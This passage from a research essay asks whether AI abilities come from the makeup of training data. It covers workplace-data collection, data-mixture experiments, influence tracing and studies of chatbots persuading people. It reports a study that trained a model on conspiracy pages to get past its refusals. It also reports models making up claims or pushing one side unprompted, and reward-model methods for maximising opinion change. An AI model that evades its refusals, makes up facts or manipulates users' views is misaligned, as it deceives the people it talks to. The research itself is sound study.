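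The team then installed software on annotators' own computers that recorded them during their normal activities. Annotators spoke their thoughts aloud as they worked, and the system matched their speech to their on-screen actions. Experts demonstrated complicated tasks, while novices attempted unfamiliar ones by exploring, making mistakes and searching the web for help. Novices are particularly useful for recording how people correct mistakes, because an expert may complete the same task without making any.

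The resulting record is partly machine-written. Speech-recognition software transcribed the audio, a language model rewrote the transcript as coherent reasoning, and the team then used programs to vary the wording and enrich the reasoning. Some cleaning was probably necessary because spoken thought is messy, but making a novice's reasoning coherent could also remove some of the hesitation and bad guesses that made it worth recording.

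Another gap in human recordings is that they contain human mistakes rather than the mistakes a particular model makes. More human traces from the web, even excellent ones, might therefore not give an agent everything it needs. To address this gap, ByteDance's team built a separate system in which the current model proposes an action and its reasoning, and an annotator accepts the proposal or replaces it. This records a correction at the point where the model would have gone wrong.

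Cost limits how many websites human demonstrations can cover. In *Towards Internet-Scale Training for Agents*, Trabucco, Sigurdsson and colleagues (2025) note that existing collections cover about 150 popular sites, out of more than 300 million on the internet. People are also often unfamiliar with less popular sites, and only 40% of the tasks they wrote for those sites were possible to carry out. Trabucco and colleagues therefore had language models write and attempt the tasks instead.

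A large employer can record far more people without hiring annotators. In April 2026, Meta told its US staff that it would log their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related applications and occasionally take snapshots of their screens, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). Meta wanted the data to help build agents that could do work tasks on their own. It argued that its models "need real examples" of people using computers (Toohey, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, 2026).

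Staff objected, partly because the logs could capture passwords and immigration documents. By June, employees could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Later that month, Meta paused the whole programme after sensitive data had been left exposed (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*). In mid-September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described the programme as suspended but not cancelled. More than 1,800 employees had signed a petition against it, and Meta had not said whether it had trained any model on the data.

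ByteDance's failed pilot suggests that such logs would have had limited value for long tasks, because they record people's actions and some of the screens but not the reasons for the actions. Meta's stated examples were simpler, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, and a record of the actions may be enough for those.

### Buying old work files

AI companies are also buying records that already exist. The best-known case is Spirit Airlines, which stopped flying in May 2026. Google won its internal data at a bankruptcy auction in August with a bid of $10 million. Early reports counted 100 million emails and 500 million messages from Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat program. SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) reports that a court filing in November gave higher numbers, including 1.9 billion emails and 664 million Teams items, along with about 30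 million lines of code.

Huxiu's *Spirit Airlines破产后内部数据被Google千万美元收购用于AI训练* (2026) adds that the data company Mercor had bid $7.5 million. When the article came out in August, the sale still needed court approval. An independent firm was to remove names and other identifying details before Google received the sensitive files.

Smaller deals are becoming routine. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) describes SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down and has handled more than 150 deals on its platform for selling their data. One founder received about $25,000 for his company's code and expected roughly $15,000 more for its workspace files. Businesses that are still running also receive offers. According to iFeng, Mercor offered the startup Warmly up to $300,000 for its chat, code, project and meeting records, but Warmly's chief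 executive declined. Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) describes offers ranging from $350,000 to $1.8 million. The brokers behind those offers say that public data is exhausted, a claim they also use as a sales pitch.

These prices are better evidence that the records are scarce than a claim in a technical report, because buyers are paying for something they apparently cannot get from the web. The prices are weak evidence that the records work as training data. According to the same summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, no company has released tests comparing real work data with the alternatives.

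Old work files also record only part of a task. An email may contain the goal and a chat message the result, but the work in between was often done in a spreadsheet or on the telephone. A buyer would have to link the ticket, the conversation and the code change before a model could learn from them as one task. Some buyers, such as Surge AI, instead use the files to build practice environments in which agents make their own attempts. The human record then helps define the task, but the model doesn't learn by imitating it.

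Demand for these archives rose suddenly in 2025, too late to have affected earlier models. Counts from open web corpora may understate how many records of work the developers of newer commercial models have used.

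## Does a model become best at what its training data holds most of?

A model becomes best at what its training data holds most of only up to a point. More text of one kind usually improves the abilities it exercises, and in small models the effect is regular enough for researchers to predict test results from the data mixture. But the most abundant text is not always the most useful. Training on advertising did little to improve small models' results on standard tests, and some skills draw heavily on text of other kinds. The third premise, that a model's abilities follow what its training data contains, therefore holds only if it allows for a good deal of transfer between kinds of text.

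### How data share enters training

If p(d) is the data share of one kind of text, d, and L(d) is the model's average loss on it, the total loss is

L = Σ p(d) L(d)

Training computes the gradient of this sum, meaning the direction of change in the model's internal numbers that would raise the loss fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way. Let g(d) be the gradient of L(d) and η the size of the step. In the simplest form of training, one step changes the loss on a particular kind of text, k, by approximately

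ΔL(k) ≈ −η Σ p(d) g(k)·g(d)

The sum covers every kind of text, including k itself, whose term is p(k) times the squared length of g(k). The mathematical case for the data explanation rests on this term, because if all the gradients are equally large, each kind of text pushes the model towards predicting that kind in proportion to its share of the data.

But the gradients rarely stay equal. Once a model predicts product pages well, their gradient shrinks, and another billion tokens of them change little. The other terms in the sum are the effects of other kinds of text on k. Training on one kind of text lowers the loss on another when their gradients point in similar directions, and raises it when they point in opposing directions.

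Through transfer, a model can learn more about one kind of text from other kinds than from that kind itself. Suppose, as an invented example, that repair logs make up 0.1% of a corpus and tutorials 4%, and that the dot product of their gradients is a tenth of the logs' own squared gradient norm. Tutorials then contribute 4% × 0.1, or 0.4%, to progress on repair logs, four times the 0.1% that the logs themselves contribute.

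### A small share of a very large corpus

In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, a kind of text with a 0.1% share has 15 billion tokens. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small models on at most 5.6 billion tokens in total. Their largest model picked the grammatical sentence in 86% of test pairs involving words such as "anymore", which usually need a negative context, and came close to the original GPT-2 models. A rare kind of text in a modern corpus can therefore contain more tokens than a small model needs to learn a good deal of grammar. Learning to carry out a long job presumably takes much more text than learning where "anymore" can go, but a kind of text's percentage of the corpus doesn't show how much more.

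Model size also affects how many facts a model learns. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained three models on two passes through the same 160 billion tokens of English web text. When asked to complete statements of fact, the model with 154 million parameters was right 16.3% of the time, the 1-billion-parameter model 28.0%, and the 8-billion-parameter model 32.4%. The largest model completed about twice as many statements correctly as the smallest, even though each fact made up the same share of the training data for all three.

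A kind of text can have a different share of the training data than it has of the web, because developers can show a model some documents more often than others. The training mixture for the open model OLMo3 shows higher-quality text more often, according to *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026). Myntti and colleagues cite experiments in which up to four passes over the same text did negligible harm. A developer could therefore roughly quadruple the share of a rare kind of text without finding any more of it. But repetition adds no variety, so four passes over the record of one failed boiler repair still show only one way for a repair to fail.

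### Training on one register at a time

Myntti and colleagues trained a separate model on each of several registers to compare what models learn from them. Every model had 1.71 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens, with some text repeated where a register had less than that. Because the amount of training was equal, the results show how useful a given quantity of each register is, not how its abundance on the web affects a model.

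The researchers then gave the models nine multiple-choice tests of school science, academic knowledge, common sense and everyday physical and social reasoning. The table shows average accuracy for some of the models.

| Training text | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Mixture of instructions, descriptions and opinion | 47.5 |
| The same mixture without opinion | 46.6 |
| Unselected web text | 45.7 |
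| Opinion | 44.7 |
| How-to instructions | 44.7 |
| Narrative | 44.1 |
| Discussion forums | 43.1 |
| News | 41.8 |
| Informational persuasion | 39.3 |
| Lyrics and poems | 35.8 |

The two persuasive registers had very different effects. The model trained on opinion text tied with the one trained on how-to text and ranked fourth in a comparison of the single-register models and a model trained on unselected text. The model trained on informational persuasion, the advertising register, did poorly on all nine tests and scored worse than guessing on the harder of the two science exams. The corpus contains about four times as much of this register as how-to text, so a register's abundance did not predict its usefulness.

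The scores on individual tests fit the idea that models learn the skills their training text uses. The how-to model beat almost all the others on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a short passage. It was among the worst on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The opinion model was strong on social reasoning, general common sense and working out whom a pronoun refers to. The social reasoning result is less certain, because no model gained more than about three percentage points on that test during training.

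All five mixtures of registers that the researchers built scored higher than unselected web text and any of the nine main registers alone. Adding opinion to instructions and descriptions raised the average by almost a point, while adding discussion forums to a broader mixture lowered it by a similar amount. The researchers trained only one model on each dataset, so chance could account for some of these smaller differences.

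A model trained on advertisements might have written excellent ones, and none of the nine tests would have revealed it. The advertising result therefore does not show that advertisements fail to teach persuasion. Myntti and colleagues make the same point about the lyrics model, which was never tested on writing songs.

### Searching for a better mixture

Wettig and colleagues varied the whole mixture instead. They made 512 random mixtures of their 24 formats and trained a 50-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of each, then did the same for topics. They fitted a regression to the results to predict, using only the data shares, how much probability a model would give to the correct answers on MMLU and HellaSwag. They then tested the regression on 50 mixtures that had not been used to fit it. For formats, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings was 0.86 on MMLU and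 0.94 on HellaSwag, where 1 is a perfect match.

That strongly supports the third premise, at least for very small models and these two tests. When the researchers changed the proportions of text, the models' relative performance changed as predicted.

The program then searched for the best mixture for each test. For HellaSwag, it raised tutorials to 5.7 times their natural share, from 3.6% of tokens to 20.2%. For MMLU, it raised science and technology to 6.4 times their share, from 4.1% to 26.3%. The researchers capped increases at 6.5 times the natural share to avoid running out of documents, so even more science might have helped. User reviews and spam fell to about zero in the MMLU mixture and in the one designed for both tests.

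To test the predictions, Wettig and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters on 29 billion tokens each. Choosing both topics and formats to suit the two tests raised the average score from 51.6% to 54.6% on the same nine tests that Myntti and colleagues used. Eight of the nine scores improved, and the other, social reasoning, fell from 49.9% to 49.3%, which is too small a change to mean much.

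Large changes in the makeup of the training data produced modest gains. With the formats chosen for HellaSwag, including more than five times as many tutorials, the HellaSwag score rose from 57.5% to 60.6%. With the topics chosen for MMLU, including more than six times as much science, the MMLU score rose from 30.3% to 32.3%, but the HellaSwag score fell by almost five points. Each mixture changed many shares at once, so the separate effects of tutorials and science are unknown, but these results give little reason to expect ability to grow in proportion to data share. The researchers also doubt that the best mixture for small models would necessarily suit large ones.

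Neither experiment measured persuasion or long tasks. In all nine tests, the model chooses among answers already written. It never has to persuade a reader, or to act, see the result and try again. The experiments do show that the mixture affects ability in general, which makes the data explanation more plausible.

### Frequency studies and deleted sentences

Earlier studies compared how often something appears in training data with how well models handle it. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) describes papers from 2022 to 2024 which found that models' reasoning depends on how common similar problems are in their training data. On factual questions, Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that a model's accuracy correlated strongly with the number of pretraining documents that mention both of the things a question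 links, such as a person and a birthplace.

Later results were less clear-cut. In their review, Sindlinger and colleagues report a 2024 finding by Zhang and colleagues that models tend to learn that two names occur together, but not necessarily how they are related. In 2025, Christoph and colleagues found that models recalled some facts even when the researchers could find no training text that mentioned both names. They attributed this to related facts and to models' general expectations about likely answers. For example, a model that has read a lot about Polish politicians could guess that another one was born in Warsaw.

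Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of models, one on a full corpus and the other on the same corpus without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical construction or fact. In models trained on at least 1.3 billion tokens, the deletions lowered accuracy to around chance or below for three of the four constructions. For words like "anymore", accuracy fell from 86% to 54%.

Facts were much harder to remove. On facts mentioned at least ten times, accuracy fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% in one corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% in the other. The deletions helped with some questions. For example, a model trained without sentences about Warsaw can become more likely to name Prague as the Czech capital, because Warsaw is now a weaker competing answer. The filter may also have missed some ways of naming the same person or place.

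Models do not always need direct examples to learn a grammatical pattern either. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Misra and Mahowald removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from the training text. Models trained on the remaining text still learned the pattern, apparently from related phrases.

Persuasion and recovery from errors would be even harder to delete, because no single sentence contains them. A researcher who removed the obvious cases would probably leave many others, so a small drop in ability would be hard to interpret.

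### What code teaches besides programming

Code is easier to separate from other text, so researchers can add or remove nearly all of it. Older studies often compared a finished model with a version given extra training on code, so they couldn't separate the effect of code from the effect of more training. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) avoided this problem in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* by training new models, with about 374 million parameters each, on controlled mixtures of code and other text.

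In one set of runs, every model trained on 132 billion tokens, and the share of code ranged from zero to 90%, so more code meant less ordinary text. In the other, every model trained on the same 132 billion tokens of ordinary text, plus added code that made up to half of the total. The researchers trained five models on each mixture from different random starting points, so the results depend less on chance than a single run would.

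Models trained on more code did better at arithmetic and at turning sentences into formal notation. One test requires models to convert sentences such as "A hedgehog ate the cake" into a logical formula that identifies the eater and the thing eaten. The test puts familiar words in grammatical positions where they did not appear during fine-tuning. But more code harmed performance on some tasks that depend on syntax, word formation or knowledge of the world.

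The gains matter for the data explanation because they come from code, which is mostly neither persuasive writing nor action traces. If code teaches a model to keep track of structure, a count of action traces will understate how much of the corpus prepares a model for technical work. But Petty and colleagues did not test whether code helps a model act over many steps, and the losses on other tasks show that transfer can be harmful.

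Training text can be useful without resembling what a person would write. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports experiments with sequences generated by simple algorithms. Specific types of sequence improved particular algorithmic skills, which suggests that models can learn a skill from the structure of their data without text about that skill.

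### Tracing answers back to documents

Another way to find out where an ability comes from is to trace a finished model's answers back to its training documents. The ideal test would remove one document, retrain the model and compare the answers, but repeating this for millions of documents is impossible. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. For a training document z and an answer q, a common form of the score is

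I(z, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

This resembles the gradient product in the training formula. A high score means that training on the document changes the model in a way that also makes the answer more likely. H describes the curvature of the loss around the model's current parameters, and researchers approximate it because the exact matrix is far too large.

Ruis and colleagues used this approach to compare factual recall with simple mathematical reasoning in two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, for their influence on the models' answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions.

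For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For reasoning questions, it appeared in 7.4% of cases for the smaller model and never for the larger. Documents that explained a method were influential instead. When the larger model had to calculate the slope of a line, the top 100 documents for every question included some that showed how to do it in code or mathematics. The same documents tended to help with slope questions that used different numbers.

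This weakens a simple argument from scarcity. One clear demonstration of a procedure can help with many problems, so a corpus may not need a record of every kind of job. But documents that helped with slopes did not generally help with arithmetic or linear equations. Calculating a slope also takes only a few steps, with no unexpected events to deal with, while a long repair requires someone to notice that a step has failed and choose another.

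The most influential documents also came disproportionately from code and from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that supplied about ten times as many of them as its share of the data would predict. StackExchange threads are among the better partial traces on the web, but the site was similarly overrepresented among the documents that made the models' answers less likely, so the result does not show that such threads are always good training data.

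Matlin and colleagues come closer to comparing social with technical ability. They scored about 5.7 million documents from OLMo3's training data for their influence on performance in tests of social and scientific reasoning. The documents were sorted by topic and format, using Wettig and colleagues' categories. Social and scientific reasoning drew on different parts of the corpus, and the difference between them was larger than the difference between social and scientific knowledge. Short texts about people and long documentation both supported social reasoning.

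They then used unlearning, which trains a finished model to get worse at predicting chosen text. Unlearning influential literary text lowered the social reasoning score more than unlearning randomly chosen text on the same topic. According to a later summary from MATS, a research training programme that supported the work, similar selective effects appeared in two other open models. Which text mattered, however, was specific to each model and its corpus.

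These results suggest that social and technical abilities can have partly separate sources, as the data explanation requires. They provide little evidence about the effect of abundance, because the researchers sampled up to 10,000 documents from each combination of topic and format and averaged the scores, so a rare combination counted as much as a common one. The social test also covers everyday situations, and a model could answer such questions well without being able to persuade anyone.

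The scores are open to doubt. Chang and colleagues found that a keyword search was better than their influence method at finding passages that state a fact, while the influence method was better at finding passages that changed the model's prediction after one more step of training. Many of the passages that changed the prediction only mentioned one of the names or made a type of answer seem more likely. The gap between the two kinds of passage narrowed as models grew and trained on more text.

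Sindlinger and colleagues could check influence scores against known sources, because their deletions had shown which abilities depended on which sentences. Up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the relevant construction when it was the easiest one to trace. The figure was at most 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself" and at most 35% for facts, though many of the remaining sentences were still relevant in some way. So a high score is a reason to examine a document, but it doesn't prove that the document taught the skill.

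Influence scores also poorly predict what would happen if a developer removed a whole kind of text. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that the scores of single documents do not add up to the effect of the group. Text that helped a model in the past may add little once the model has learned from it. Unlearning is only a partial check, because the suppressed behaviour can return after further training on unrelated facts.

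Their main example is a 2025 experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language, which, like persuasion, is a manner of writing that can appear in almost any document. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced it by no more than 10%. Removing half of the corpus reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Penalising about 2% of tokens during training cut toxicity by a factor of four to ten. If persuasive language is scattered in the same way, a model could learn it from a corpus with no advertisements.

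## Does persuasive skill come from persuasive text?

Experiments on people suggest that language models get much of their persuasive skill from pretraining. Open models can persuade after only general chat training, and those with more pretraining persuade better. The experiments do not show that persuasive text in the pretraining data is responsible. Models tend to be most persuasive when they make many factual claims, which they could have learned from encyclopedias and news reports as well as from editorials. Changes in post-training can also affect persuasiveness as much as a very large increase in pretraining.

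### Persuasion after general chat training

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies that tested 19 models on 707 political issues. The participants were 42,357 UK adults, some of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. The newest models dated from spring 2025, so they are well behind today's.

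Each participant rated a policy from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated the policy again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final rating between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

To separate the effects of pretraining and post-training, the researchers gave ten open models from the Qwen and Llama families the same chat training, none of it aimed at persuasion. They used 100,000 general conversations, after removing refusals and references to being an AI. Among these models, the persuasive effect grew by 1.83 points (95% interval: 1.42 to 2.25) for every tenfold increase in pretraining compute (the amount of calculation used). Since the chat training was identical, the improvement most likely came from pretraining.

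A link between pretraining compute and persuasiveness only partly supports the idea that persuasive skill comes from persuasive text. Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, regardless of what the tokens contain. A model that learned to persuade from editorials should improve with compute, but so should a model that learned from encyclopedias or simply became better at following the instruction to persuade.

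Knowledge may be part of the reason larger models persuaded more people, since their claims also tended to be more accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims with a search-enabled language model, whose ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. In the first study, 40% of the smallest Qwen model's claims were accurate, compared with 74% of the largest Llama's. Across the chat-tuned models, the share of accurate claims rose by about five percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute.

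Most persuasive texts also address a reader who cannot reply. A single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved opinion by 2.9 points more than the message did. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinion by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 points more. A model could learn to write such a message by imitating leaflets and opinion columns. Forum arguments are a more likely source for the skill of answering a particular person's objections, although the conversations may also have worked better simply because they were longer.

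### What post-training changes

Among models post-trained by their developers, more compute did not reliably mean more persuasion. The estimated gain was 0.32 points per tenfold increase in compute, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 or Grok-3, both of which were probably much larger.

The clearest comparison is between that version of GPT-4o and the one from August 2024. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two as the same size and different only in post-training. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive. They estimate that training a model with a hundred times the compute of the leading models of the time would have added only 3.2 points. Outsiders cannot tell what OpenAI changed, so the cause could be anything from a new answer style to direct training on what users find convincing.

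Post-training may have a large effect because it leads the model to use a skill it already had, rather than because it creates the skill. The researchers' experiment with a reward model, a program that scores possible replies, supports this interpretation. They trained the reward model on 56,283 conversations from the first study to predict how far a participant's opinion would move. In the second study, a Llama model wrote 12 possible replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

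This added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3. The effect of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August GPT-4o. The procedure did not alter the Llama models themselves, so they could already write the more persuasive replies after pretraining and ordinary chat training, but they did not reliably do so. Models post-trained by their developers gained only 0.63 points on average, possibly because their 12 or 20 candidate replies were more alike.

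Imitation had a much smaller effect. When the researchers fine-tuned the Llama models on 9,270 of the most successful dialogues from the first study, the persuasive effect rose by 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from zero. This is only weak evidence against the idea that persuasive skill grows steadily with the amount of persuasive text a model is trained on, because 9,270 dialogues are very few beside the persuasive text in a pretraining corpus, and the models may already have learned what the dialogues could teach.

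The way the researchers chose the dialogues may also have limited the result. They predicted each participant's final opinion from their first opinion, demographic details and other answers, then kept the quarter of conversations in which opinion had moved furthest beyond the prediction. But a person's rating can move because the argument was good, because they were unusually receptive, or because they moved the slider carelessly, so many of the selected dialogues probably contained ordinary arguments. The reward model was trained on failures as well as successes, which gave it a better chance of detecting the differences between them.

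### Rhetoric or information?

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned one of eight prompts to each persuasive conversation. In the basic prompt, they told the model only to be as persuasive as possible. In others, they asked it to tell stories, appeal to the participant's moral values, cite what other people think, or listen at length before arguing. In the information prompt, they told it to lead with new facts and evidence and to build a logical case instead of an emotional one.

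The information prompt worked best, with an effect of 10.60 points compared with 8.34 for the basic prompt. Moral appeals and extended listening did worse than the basic prompt. The models appeared to follow their instructions, because when GPT-4o graded 1,000 of the conversations, the assigned strategy was on average the most prominent. The result applies only to these techniques as AI uses them, since a personal story, for example, may be less persuasive from a chatbot than from a neighbour.

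Persuasion also tended to rise with the number of checkable claims. The correlation was 0.77, but the interval was very wide, from 0.09 to 0.99, because there were only eight prompts. Each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion. The March GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt, compared with fewer than 10 with the other prompts.

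Chatbots can fit many such claims into a conversation because they write most of it. In a similar experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the median conversation contained 614 words from the chatbot and 68 from the participant.

Claims did not have to be true to persuade, but being false did not seem to make them more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use invented information, its accuracy fell slightly and its persuasive effect did not rise. After controlling for the total number of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate ones made a conversation more persuasive. However, the March version of GPT-4o was both more persuasive and less accurate than the August version, so training that encourages a model to make more claims may also encourage it to make some up.

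These results fit poorly with the idea that models learned to persuade by absorbing the emotional and stylistic tricks of advertising. They fit better with the idea that models persuade because they can recall a great deal about almost any subject. If so, encyclopedia entries, news reports, textbooks and scientific papers would matter at least as much as advertisements, and the abundance of persuasive text would not explain the skill.

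There are two reasons not to go that far. First, the number of claims leaves much of the reward model's benefit unexplained. Choosing replies by score added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points per claim would account for about 0.35 points of the 2.32-point gain. The calculation is rough, because the 0.30 figure comes from comparing prompts, but it suggests that the chosen replies were also better in other ways, such as using more relevant facts or answering the participant's objection more directly.

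The other reason is that persuasive text is full of facts, already sorted by the side they support. Suppose a model has to argue against raising the minimum wage. A statistical report may give the number of small firms in each region, while an editorial connects that number to the risk of closures. A model might learn to make such connections from editorials, court judgments or economics papers. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments cannot show which, because nobody traced the models' claims back to their training documents. In Myntti and colleagues' experiment, opinion text was as useful as how-to text on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, but those tests don't settle the question either.

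### Why fine-tuning worked in a smaller study

In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result on imitation. They assigned 835 people in the United States to five groups. Each person read a text on each of ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny, and rated the issue before and after reading.

Three groups read texts from successive versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers first trained it on web pages that promoted conspiracy theories, because it otherwise refused some requests to make a text more persuasive. Next they fine-tuned it on arguments from a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. Finally, they used preference optimisation to train it to favour whichever of two arguments had moved readers further. A fourth group read texts by GPT-4, and the fifth read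 a single neutral sentence stating the position.

Fine-tuning on arguments made the model 0.30 standard deviations more persuasive than it had been after the conspiracy training, where one standard deviation is the typical spread in opinion change between people. Preference optimisation added a negligible 0.03. GPT-4's texts were no more persuasive than the neutral sentence.

The table compares the two fine-tuning experiments.

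| | Hackenburg and colleagues | Dalmiere and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model before fine-tuning | Llama models with general chat training | Llama model trained on conspiracy pages |
| Text it imitated | 9,270 successful dialogues | Single arguments, each for a stated claim |
| What participants saw | A conversation | One text per issue |
| Size of the experiment | Thousands of people per condition | 164 and 175 people in the two groups |
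| Result of fine-tuning | +0.26 points (p = 0.23) | +0.30 standard deviations (p = 0.006) |

The starting model is probably the most important difference. Training on conspiracy pages may have made the model worse at arguing for an assigned position. If so, some of the later improvement only restored lost skill. Dalmiere and colleagues did not test the original model on people, so the size of any loss is unknown.

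Fine-tuning can also make a model more willing to argue without improving its arguments. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the non-deceptive arguments in the same Anthropic dataset, which has only 1,294 arguments about 56 claims in total. They measured how often the model tried to persuade a simulated user without being asked to. The rate rose from 23% to 59% on conspiracy theories and from 59% to 72% on harmless matters of opinion. The fine-tuned model often took a side where the original had usually given a balanced answer.

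A change like that could explain much of Dalmiere and colleagues' result, because a one-sided text is likely to persuade readers more than a balanced one. It would have made less difference in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment. Their models were trained on conversations without refusals and prompted to persuade, so there was less reluctance to remove.

The format of the training text matters too. Learning to imitate single arguments trains a model on the same task as writing a single text. Imitating a whole dialogue is harder because the right reply depends on what the other person has just said.

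The smaller study also deserves less weight. Its analysis was not preregistered, and its result for GPT-4 is hard to reconcile with the 6.1-point effect of a single GPT-4o message in the larger study. Differences in participants, issues and models may explain the conflict, but a comparison between groups of about 160 people can also easily miss a modest effect. For the same reason, the tiny gain from preference optimisation does not prove that the method is useless. The researchers point out that its training pairs came from the same arguments they had already used for fine-tuning, which left the model little new to learn.

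If fine-tuning on arguments does improve persuasion, that would show that a small amount of persuasive text can change how a pretrained model writes, but not that models usually learn to persuade from persuasive text in pretraining.

### Persuasion without a record of its effect

Web text rarely records whether an attempt at persuasion worked. Advertisements and editorials, for example, don't usually include data on the sales they produced or the minds they changed. The pretraining loss therefore treats effective and ineffective ones the same way, so a model trained on both learns to write a typical advertisement or editorial, which may not be a persuasive one.

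Persuasive text thus has a gap comparable to the missing steps in records of work, though a less serious one, because a leaflet is still a complete attempt at persuasion. The gap could explain why models trained on so much argument still gained from a reward model trained on measured changes of opinion.

Some online text does record whether it persuaded someone. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and mark the replies that changed their view. These marks are closer to a record of persuasion than almost anything else on the web, although they come from people who have said they are open to changing their minds.

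Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used text from this forum, debate.org and two other collections to train models to persuade. They took claims from the human discussions and had one model argue for each claim while another played the listener. Reinforcement learning rewarded the first model when the listener's stance moved in the intended direction. Even a model with 3 billion parameters improved substantially, and the improvement carried over to other listener models. Forty-five people reviewed some of the conversations and generally found the listener's changes of opinion reasonable, but this does not show that the trained model would persuade the reviewers themselves.

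Engagement counts are far more common than marks for changed views, but they are much weaker evidence of persuasion. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) uses them to build 1.57 million pairs of social media posts. According to Dalmiere and colleagues, the posts in each pair have the same author, similar content and similar dates, but one received many more likes. Training that drew on such data made smaller models more persuasive by the paper's own measures. However, likes often come from people who already agree, and a post can receive thousands without changing anyone's mind.

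Ordinary pretraining may not preserve even these counts, because developers usually reduce a page to its main text. *Large Content And Behavior Models To Understand, Simulate, And Optimize Content* (2023) restores the counts by training models on text accompanied by "behavior tokens", which record likes, shares, clicks and purchases. The paper adds these tokens on the grounds that language models are not normally designed to predict how a message will affect its recipients.

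### Removing persuasive text from pretraining

No published study appears to have removed persuasive text from a pretraining corpus, trained a model on the rest, and measured how well the model persuades people. That experiment would test the strong version of the data explanation much more directly than any of the studies above.

Testing this would require at least three corpora of equal size. The first would be an ordinary web corpus. For the second, researchers would identify persuasive documents by purpose rather than format and replace them with expository ones on the same topics. For example, they would replace editorials about the minimum wage with explanations of it. For the third, they would replace an equal amount of randomly chosen text, to measure the effect of replacement itself.

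The researchers would then give all three models the same chat training, after removing persuasive conversations from it. Otherwise, the chat data could restore some of what they had taken out. Each model would try to persuade people under two conditions, once from memory and once with a sheet of relevant facts. The fact sheet would help to separate rhetoric from information:

- If the model without persuasive text did worse in both conditions, it probably lacked some skill in arguing.
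- If it did worse only from memory, persuasive text had mainly supplied it with facts.
- If it did equally well in both, other text was enough to teach persuasion.

Tests of other abilities would show whether any loss was specific to persuasion.

Recruiting enough people looks feasible, since Hackenburg and colleagues had 29,560 participants in their first study alone. When they compared two prompts on about 3,600 people, the margin of error was about one point in either direction. With the same spread of opinions, a study would need nearly 4,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, or about 23,000 people for three models in two conditions.

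Pretraining would be the expensive part. The models would have to be large enough to persuade people, or the experiment couldn't show whether removing persuasive text reduces that skill. The Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which moved opinion by about 6 points before any training in persuasion, was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens. A smaller model trained on less text would cost far less, but its arguments might be too weak for the comparison to show a difference. The filtering would also be imperfect, so a model might remain persuasive because of arguments left in its training data.

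A test that needs less compute could use existing models. The DCLM-fasttext filter keeps a larger share of the formats that often contain argument than FineWeb-Edu does. Researchers could take models of equal size trained on data from each filter, give them identical chat training and compare how much they persuade people. But the filters also differ in how much factual and instructional text they keep, which could also explain a difference in persuasion.

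## Can the missing steps be reconstructed from finished work?

A language model can write a plausible history for a finished piece of work, and training on such histories can help another model slightly more than training on the finished work. In the most direct test, by Zeng and colleagues, the advantage was about two points on a programming test and one point on a test of agent skills. These gains only weakly support the data explanation. A stronger model wrote the histories, so the model trained on them may have benefited from the stronger model's writing rather than from the restored steps.

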